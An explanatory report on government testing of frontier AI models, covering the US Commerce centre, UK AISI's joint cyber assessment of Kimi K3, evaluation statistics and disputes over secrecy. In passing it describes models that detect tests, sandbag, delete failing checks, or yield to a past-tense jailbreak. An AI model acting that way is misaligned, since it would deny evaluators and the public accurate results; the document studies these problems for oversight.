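# Government evaluation of frontier AI models: the US Commerce Department's testing programme and what such tests can show

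## What an AI evaluation is and what follows from its result

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model under stated conditions, meant to support a claim about what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 some governments have tested them too. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this testing. In the United States, it is done by a small Department of Commerce centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre has had three names since 2023, and its documents from June 2025 to autumn 2026 use the second, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their date. They test some of these models before public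 release, in what are called pre-deployment evaluations.

People have to test a model to find out what it can do, because its abilities cannot be read from its design. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from a training run, and that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. The report rates testing methods as immature and describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the world. It also says that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because more models now distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

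### One evaluation from start to finish

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. On 23 July the British and American bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's skill at cyberattacks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It is a good example to follow because it is short and has obvious limits.

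An evaluation starts from a question about risk, in this case how Kimi K3 compares with the strongest existing models at breaking into computer systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in 2026. The document tells testers to write down why they are testing before they choose any test, and then to define exactly what they mean to measure. That definition limits the claims they can make.

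Testers cannot measure the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, sets out the usual sequence. It begins with a risk model, which describes who might do what harm and by which steps. Testers then choose proxy tasks that resemble those steps, decide the settings in which the model will attempt them, and collect the results. Kimi K3 was tested on two sets of tasks. The first, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far a model gets from triggering the flaw towards arbitrary code execution, the point at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack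 path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The result also depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester who uses the public interface gets the same refusals as a customer, and a refusal can hide an ability. Testers therefore often ask for a version without safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal or a filter on inputs and outputs. Testers who have the weights can also retrain the model for the task. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models, whose weights the developers keep private, with system-level safeguards switched off. The comparison with Kimi K3 therefore concerns what the models can do. A member of the public who tried the same attacks with an American model would have got less out of it, because the public versions have those safeguards on. The hosting arrangements for Kimi K3 allowed only a selection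 of tests.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques including better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and placing the model in a "scaffold", a program that feeds the model's output back to it and lets it act step by step. A model with tools that takes many steps towards a goal is called an agent. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

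Testers can also make the opposite mistake of tuning their prompts to the same questions on which they will report results. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it recommends using two to five items to experiment with and 70 to 80% of the items for tuning, and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

Then the testers run the tasks and score them. Each attempt on the simulated network was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and Kimi K3 had ten attempts. Testers need several attempts because a model's output varies from run to run, even at settings meant to remove the randomness. A program can check which steps the model reached on a simulated network. Essays and plans need a judge, often another language model with a marking scheme, and the International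 Network wants testers to check such judges against human markers on a sample. It also wants testers to read the logs, because models have earned points by looking up answers online or by deleting the check they were failing.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable model with public weights. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution (0 of 41), while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 of 41. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

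The last step is the report, and its value depends largely on how much it discloses about the earlier steps. UK AISI and CAISI stated the token budget and the state of the safeguards. They also disclosed that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber skill rests on ExploitBench alone, which gives it a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models. They listed ways in which their network is easier to attack than a real one: it has no defenders or defensive software, nothing happens to an intruder who trips an alarm, and the designers built in a path to the goal.

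### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The ten attempts on the network were a capability test. Capability is what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, so they help the model as much as they can and try to overcome any refusals.

A safeguard test studies a model's refusals. Testers leave the protections on and see whether they hold, usually while trying to defeat them. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, and they report no need for tricks. Even stronger protections can sometimes be defeated with a simple trick. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

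Propensity is what a model tends to do of its own accord in a given kind of situation, so the tester has to avoid steering it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a capability test would have missed the difference. Propensity tests are also the most affected when a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because it may behave well only then.

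These kinds of result are easy to confuse in a headline. A model's refusal reflects its safeguards and shows almost nothing about its capability. A high capability score does not show whether an ordinary user could reach that capability through the product, or whether the model would ever use it unprompted.

### From a score to "can" and "cannot"

An official with the Kimi K3 results on the desk might be tempted by any of five claims, each of which needs more support than the one before it:

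1. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens for each.
2. Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself.
3. Kimi K3 cannot write an exploit that gains arbitrary code execution in V8.
4. Publishing Kimi K3's weights would raise the damage from cyberattacks by a given amount.
5. Kimi K3 is safe to publish.

UK AISI and CAISI made the first claim. They also made the second, on the condition that someone directs the model and gives it initial access to the network. They reported the failures behind the third claim but did not call them an inability, and they published no estimate of the fourth or fifth kind.

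Even the first claim has premises, though most are routine. The scoring has to be right, the test questions have to be free of errors, and the model behind the interface has to be the one named in the report, in working order. The last premise can fail because companies that host the same model may compress its weights to save memory or configure it wrongly. The International Network warns that the capabilities can then differ materially, and it advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores before they trust the set-up.

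The second claim follows from the first if the success was genuine. One success is enough to show that the model can do the task, though not that it succeeds often. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a result as a lower bound: the model can do at least this much. Extending the claim to similar tasks needs a further premise. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a test set, it is fair to predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attackers do not choose their targets from a test set. A model that saw the solution during training may also have recalled it without being able to solve anything new. The claim is therefore worded narrowly ("small, weakly defended"). The lower bound can also be far below the model's true ability when a test is too easy. UK AISI found that two models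 of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, so the suite could no longer show the limits of their ability.

The third claim, that a model cannot do something, is harder to support. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor prompt or the wrong tools, run out of budget, refused, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging and have produced in experiments. Only a lack of ability supports the claim, and these causes can look alike from the outside. The standard example is from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of its day, exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error) in a test called CyberSecEval 2. A project named Naptime later gave the same model a better scaffold. According to Barnett and Thiergart, it then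 exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

Token budget has the same effect on current models. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI reported that no model it tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, all of them would have been recorded as unable to complete it. UK AISI also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The longest tasks matter most for risk, but they also need the most tokens, so they are the ones a fixed limit cuts off.

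Testers can raise the compute budget in stages and plot the score against it. While the curve still rises, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the curve flattens, failure begins to count as evidence that the model lacks the ability, as on the medical test HealthBench, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing the whole curve for this reason, but cautions that a flat stretch may come from how the testers set up the run.

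Barnett and Thiergart go further and hold that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to know when they have elicited its best performance. That seems logically right, but it proves less about misuse by people because, as they note, testers need only cover what a human attacker could draw out of the model, not everything latent in it. A team that can retrain the model, spend heavily and switch off its safeguards has a real advantage over an amateur with a subscription. If that team fails at a task, it is reasonable to infer that an amateur could not do it with the product as sold. The team's advantage is smaller over a hostile state and disappears once the weights are public. The inference also fails for a model acting on its own against its makers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no tester found.

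### What a number of runs can show

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with the same probability *p* on every run, and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest *p* that still fits a row of failures at the usual 95% level, set that chance to 5% and solve:

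(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For ten failures in ten runs, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% (the shortcut gives 30%), so a model that failed all ten times might still succeed in about one run in four. The bound falls to 3% after a hundred runs without a success and to 0.3% after a thousand.

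Tests can miss rare faults for the same reason. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that 100 test runs will all miss it. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching the fault needs about 3,000 runs. If the rate were the same in normal use, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce the fault about 1,000 times a day.

A low success rate is also misleading when a user can try again. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The 64% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked and can easily try again, while the 5% figure applies to someone who needs the job done right the first time. Reports should therefore state how many attempts a score is based on, and whether it is an average or the share of tasks solved at least once.

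Small samples also make comparisons between models less certain. Kimi K3's one completion in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. The two best models in earlier tests completed the same network in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and 6 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Completions alone are therefore fairly weak evidence of a real difference between 1 in 10 and 6 in 10. The average number of steps reached, 17 versus 28.5, is better evidence because it also counts progress in unfinished runs.

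These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false. If a misconfigured tool blocks the model, ten runs will all fail for the same reason and provide little more information than one. The calculations can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. If a model averages 5% on a benchmark because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, twenty attempts at each task still yield 5%, not the 64% expected if every attempt had an independent 5% chance. For Kimi K3's score of 0 of 41 on ExploitBench, the formula would give an upper bound of 7%. Because the 41 tasks were different flaws in one piece of software, that bound could at most describe the average over flaws chosen in the same way, and some particular flaw might be easy for the model. Human attackers' attempts are not independent either, because attackers learn from each failure and have better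 odds on the next attempt.

Statistical methods can help with part of this. NIST's report AI 800-3 takes the scores of 22 frontier AI models on three common benchmarks and applies a family of statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and separate the sources of variation in the scores. These methods give better error bars, but they cannot correct for a prompt that nobody tried. Neither can the 3/*n* rule, which bounds the success rate only under the conditions of the test.

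### From an ability to a risk, and to "safe"

The fourth claim, about how much a release would add to real-world risk, depends on facts that no test of the model can provide: how many people want to do the harm, what stops them now, whether defenders would notice and, most importantly, what attackers could already use. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the amount by which a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Four closed models had completed "The Last Ones" before Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 adds little for an attacker who can get round the safeguards on one of those models. But an attacker who needs a model on a private machine, where no company can see its use, previously had GLM-5.2 and now has something clearly better. The same test result can therefore support a small or a considerable increase in risk, depending on the attacker.

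Studies with human participants measure one part of this directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the usual aids, such as an internet search. The difference is called uplift. To estimate expected damage from uplift, evaluators must also estimate how many people would try and how often the rest of their plan would work. Good test scores do not establish how a model will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

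Calling a system "safe" requires all of that, plus a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Engineers in other industries argue for safety with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the simplest version for AI, the inability argument, which holds that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The paper states that it does not claim such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

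The approach is useful because it requires every premise to be stated, so critics can challenge each one. But an inability argument consists of the third claim repeated for each dangerous ability, plus the premise that the list of dangerous abilities is complete. Barnett and Thiergart doubt both parts, the second because testers look only for threats they have thought of. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that failing to find risks by attacking a model does not show that the risk is low, especially when the testers had little access or time. The argument also stops working as models improve. After Kimi K3 completed the network attack, nobody could argue that it was unable to harm small and badly defended firms. Any argument for safety then has to rest on safeguards, on the strength of defences elsewhere, or on a judgement that the benefits are worth the risk.

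### Why a result ages

Testers examine one version of a model, on certain days, with the tools they have at the time. The version released to the public may differ, because the developer can continue training after the test, change the standing instructions, add or loosen filters, or connect the model to a browser and a company's files. Customers use a system built around the model, and members of the International Network agree that such systems need testing too. UK AISI says that how to test them remains an open question.

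Changes in a model's surroundings can raise its score even when its weights stay the same, as when GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 100%. Computing also gets cheaper, and UK AISI points out that abilities too expensive to use today may become affordable later. A result from a 2.5-million-token run shows what the model did with a small computing budget at the time of the test, and someone reading it two years later should assume that attackers can afford more. Comparisons between generations are especially affected because newer models gain more from extra computing, so a limit that was fair to last year's models may hide much of the progress in this year's.

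Kimi K3 shows how quickly test results can go out of date. UK AISI and CAISI tested a hosted model. Moonshot then released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported, so anyone with enough hardware could retrain it, remove what safeguards it had or give it better tools. The finding that it can complete the simulated network attack still holds, because copies of those weights will remain. The finding that it never reached arbitrary code execution in V8 was weak to begin with, and every new scaffold or retrained copy makes it weaker. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, which also makes the old safeguard results obsolete, but by making the product safer. In both cases evaluators have to run the tests again, which requires continued access to the model.

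## The Commerce Department's evaluation centre and its access to models

An evaluator needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards switched off. The Commerce Department's centre gets that help through voluntary agreements. Since June 2026 it has shared responsibility for evaluating frontier models with the security agencies, because President Trump gave them the leading role in a new process for judging the models' cyber abilities.

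### From "Safety" to "Super Intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in Britain. It placed the institute inside NIST, which writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate AI companies. According to the EA Crux Project's reference page *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024, and the initial budget was $10 million. In its first year or so, the institute drafted guidance on how developers should assess and reduce the risks of their models, signed agreements with two developers, and tested models jointly with its British counterpart.

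Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The engineering society ASME, in *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, quoted the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new name dropped the word "safety". The centre's new tasks were to examine foreign AI systems for their effect on US interests, coordinate with the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and represent the United States in international discussions.

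The centre's priorities had moved a long way by 27 March 2026, when NIST gave a presentation listing five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not explicitly include the risk that an American model might harm the public, although "secure deployment" is broad enough to cover some of it.

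The centre's change of name in autumn 2026 mattered less. On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within two weeks, presumably because of the order, news agencies were calling the centre by its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On NIST's page, the centre's mission statement begins with its role as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on "commercial SI systems". Purdue University's page on its partnership with the centre has the older version of the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI".

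### What the agreements provide

The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The Trump administration later renegotiated these partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before deployment, assessment after it, and research on capabilities and security, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

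Typically, a developer gives the centre access to an unreleased model, often a version with reduced safeguards. The centre's staff then test it, and specialists from other parts of government can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute set up the taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. The founding members included the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

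The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is probably a government evaluator's greatest advantage over a private one. To find out whether a model gives correct help with a nuclear weapon, for example, testers need questions whose answers are secret and markers who are allowed to know them. A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it cannot give them access to classified information. The taskforce lets the small centre borrow people with that access from the agencies that employ them.

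By May 2026 the centre counted more than 40 evaluations. The total shows that the agreements were in use but not how extensive the testing was, since an evaluation might be a few days of automated questions or several weeks of attempted attacks. Most results were not published, and developers that cooperated with the centre mostly received theirs in private. In early June 2026, the list of the centre's news on NIST's website included only a handful of model assessments: two joint tests with the British institute from 2024, and later reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre could examine DeepSeek's models without an agreement because their weights are public.

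The centre has also signed other kinds of agreement, including a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data and models without exposing them. An agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, brings the centre's evaluation work into purchasing for USAi, the GSA's platform for AI tools. Purchasing could become a useful source of influence, since a company that wants government customers has a reason to submit to the government's tests even when no law requires it.

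### What the agreements leave to the developer

The texts of the developer agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders know them mainly from announcements. On the announced terms, a developer has no legal duty to submit a particular model, and the centre cannot delay a release. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and the rest of the government, but the company decides whether to add safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer.

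Testers may also get a model too late to evaluate it thoroughly. A company that handed over a model two days before launch would still have given access before release, but testers would have too little time for most of the work described in the previous section, such as building a good scaffold, repeating the runs and reading the logs. Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders cannot check whether they set a minimum period for testing or require the developer to report later changes to the model.

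Companies have had reasons to cooperate with the centre. They can learn about dangers that their own staff lack the clearance to study, and a government test may reassure customers and politicians. In a policy paper of June 2026, OpenAI asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. That is evidence that the company finds the tests useful, but weaker evidence that they are demanding, because a company could also support the centre if it preferred a voluntary partner to a regulator.

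Other parts of the government may have powers that the centre lacks. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration, in a separate approach, required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing gives no legal basis for the step, but it does suggest that a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider what other officials might do with the results.

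### Executive Order 14409

Trump created a second route for examining unreleased models on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process and a framework for access. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

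The testing process is a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the number and nature of the tests to the officials. It gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Grammatically, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. The order does not separately name anyone to rule on an individual model, though the NSA director is the obvious candidate.

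The framework for access is voluntary, and the officials had to design it with developers. Under it a developer should be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

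The order sets a period of up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*. News reports have tended to describe this as a period before release in general, as CBS News did in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The difference matters when a release has several stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could repair their defences before the technology became widely available. Under the order, the government's period with such a model would come before the partners received it, and the public release could follow much later. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer five days and still comply with the order.

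Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. An official therefore cannot use it to forbid the release of a model that crosses the threshold. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The order therefore creates no veto, but it does not rule out government intervention by other means.

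The order leaves Commerce a small role. The three lead officials must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, when they set up the process and the framework. The NSA director does not have to consult Commerce on the determination, and the order never mentions the centre. It does allow coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", so the centre could do some of the testing if the lead officials want it to.

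There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, because the NSA employs people who attack and defend computer systems and already has secret knowledge of unpatched vulnerabilities that would make a cyber test realistic. But the order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and unusually helpful with biological weapons would not be a covered frontier model. The centre's agreements cover more than cyber capabilities, which is one reason the new process cannot simply replace them.

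The Congressional Research Service identifies further gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing appropriations, so the agencies received no new money for the added work. The government also creates an attractive target for hackers by collecting sensitive details of models and vulnerabilities in federal systems.

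### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The test metrics were also secret, according to Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

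The Croatian news site tportal, in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework. On 4 August, hours before a White House briefing for companies, Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that these three firms and Meta had yet to see the details of the finished framework. Semafor also reported that the framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the centre's existing practice may be the best available guide to it.

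In September, a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished and that companies did not have to disclose whether they took part or what the tests found. It also reported that OpenAI had submitted its model GPT-6 Astra for review. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

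As a result, the public cannot tell how the order works in practice. When the government announces that it has reviewed a model, NSA specialists may have spent a month attacking it, or a short exchange may have ended with the model classed as below the threshold. When there is no announcement, the developer may never have asked for a review.

### The halt to public assessments

In the week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to the report, the centre continued to evaluate models internally, and White House officials had also told it to take down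 its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's news list from early June has no entry for those agreements, which is consistent with the report but weak evidence on its own.

The Journal described a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluations. Other officials were annoyed at Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had assigned a new group to do what the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum issued the same week as the order left the centre out of its section on AI threats. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

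The centre has continued to publish some documents. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute came out on 23 July, about six weeks after the reported instruction. Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. Under its newest name, the centre has also issued guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which is listed on NIST's news page. The reported halt applies to assessments of particular models, which readers would need in order to know what the government has found.

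Members of Congress began asking in August why those reports had stopped. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, covers several problems at the centre, including the halt in reports and the turnover of directors. In April a former Anthropic researcher took over the centre and lost the post within days. The Associated Press wrote that the government fired him, while the Journal wrote that the White House asked him to resign. Some officials connected his departure with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

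The Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre reportedly started with the same amount in 2024. If both figures are correct, its funding has not changed while the number of developers with agreements rose from two to five and the models became much more expensive to test properly.

### Reporting to the White House

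On 12 October the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said that there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

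The Associated Press gave a less specific account in November. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told it that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account and the earlier one agree on the direction of the change and come from different kinds of source, so the core of the story is fairly credible. The details remain uncertain, including whether the arrangement covers more than three people. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

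Critics fear that political staff could influence findings on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. Officials could interfere without falsifying a result, by delaying a report until after a product launch, choosing which models the centre examines, or leaving an awkward finding unpublished. An informal reporting line makes such interference harder to detect because no public document shows who approved what.

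Others think, with some justification, that the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the president. A test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the centre had neither the power to delay a release nor a secure place in the June order. Being in Commerce had not protected it from losing a director within days or being told to stop publishing. It also never had much legal independence, because Lutnick could rename it and redirect its work by announcement.

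The evidence so far somewhat favours the critics. When the Associated Press wrote about the centre, it had no permanent director and no reported budget increase, so its loss of independence was already visible but the hoped-for benefits had not yet appeared. That could change quickly if the White House gave the centre a formal role in the classified testing and the staff to carry it out.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force and is charged with coordinating federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a leading role, and neither man comes from Commerce. The centre now works alongside this force, an NSA-led testing process and two White House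 offices, and there is no public account of who decides when they disagree about a model.

### How much should be secret

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that such appointments push model safety towards national security, where officials expect discretion and secrecy. He argued that decisions of "immense public consequence" need a public explanation. He also thought the emphasis on security overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

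Security is a strong reason to keep some of the material secret. A realistic cyber test may contain unpatched vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit if it were published. If the tasks leaked into training data, later models could score well by recalling the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Even a detailed ranking might help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal. Developers may also give testers more access when they trust the testers to keep secrets.

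But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. CyberSecEval 2 was a public test, so the Naptime project could show that GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% came largely from a poor set-up. If the test had been classified, officials might have gone on believing that score. The same error could happen in the new process. If the testers use a weak scaffold or too few tokens, they may put a dangerous model below the threshold, and few people would be able to notice. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but this will help catch errors only if some of those researchers are free to disagree.

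The Kimi K3 assessment disclosed its methods and their weaknesses without printing a working exploit. The centre could report on American models in the same way, perhaps after a delay that gave developers time to fix what it found. A crash-test agency, to use the Associated Press's comparison, publishes results that buyers can use, even when car makers would prefer to keep them private.

Secrecy is hardest to defend for the framework's procedures. According to tportal, a White House official told Axios that the administration can withhold information that is not classified. That implies that at least part of the framework contains no state secrets. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefings need to see such parts to decide whether to volunteer. A small developer about to publish a model's weights has more at stake than most, since it cannot recall them if the government later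 finds a problem.

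## Benchmark comparisons published by the Commerce centre

The centre's published assessments deal mostly with Chinese models whose weights are public. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it reported on several DeepSeek models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, in addition to the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Each report compares the Chinese model with American ones, mainly on benchmarks. In May 2026 the centre estimated from its scores that the Chinese frontier was about eight months behind the American one.

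### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, so a program only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to repair real bugs in open-source software, and a program then tests the repaired code. In capture-the-flag challenges, which come from hacking competitions, the model has to find a secret string (the "flag") by breaking into a system or searching its files.

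A score also depends on the set-up, and the centre described its own most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Staff ran the model on the centre's cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. They then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, to check that they had configured the model correctly. For most multi-step tasks, they used one standard scaffold for all models and limited each attempt to 500,000 or one million "weighted tokens". In this unit, an output token counts as 1 and a new input token as 0.23, and each reading of a token adds 0.02. An agent rereads its history at each step, so if all tokens counted equally, rereading would use up most of the limit.

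Small choices in how a model is tested can affect its score as much as the budget does. Z.ai supplies a special prompt for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on the same tests. The model also scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in this assessment but 24% in the one that UK AISI and CAISI published two weeks later, and the two bodies did not explain the change.

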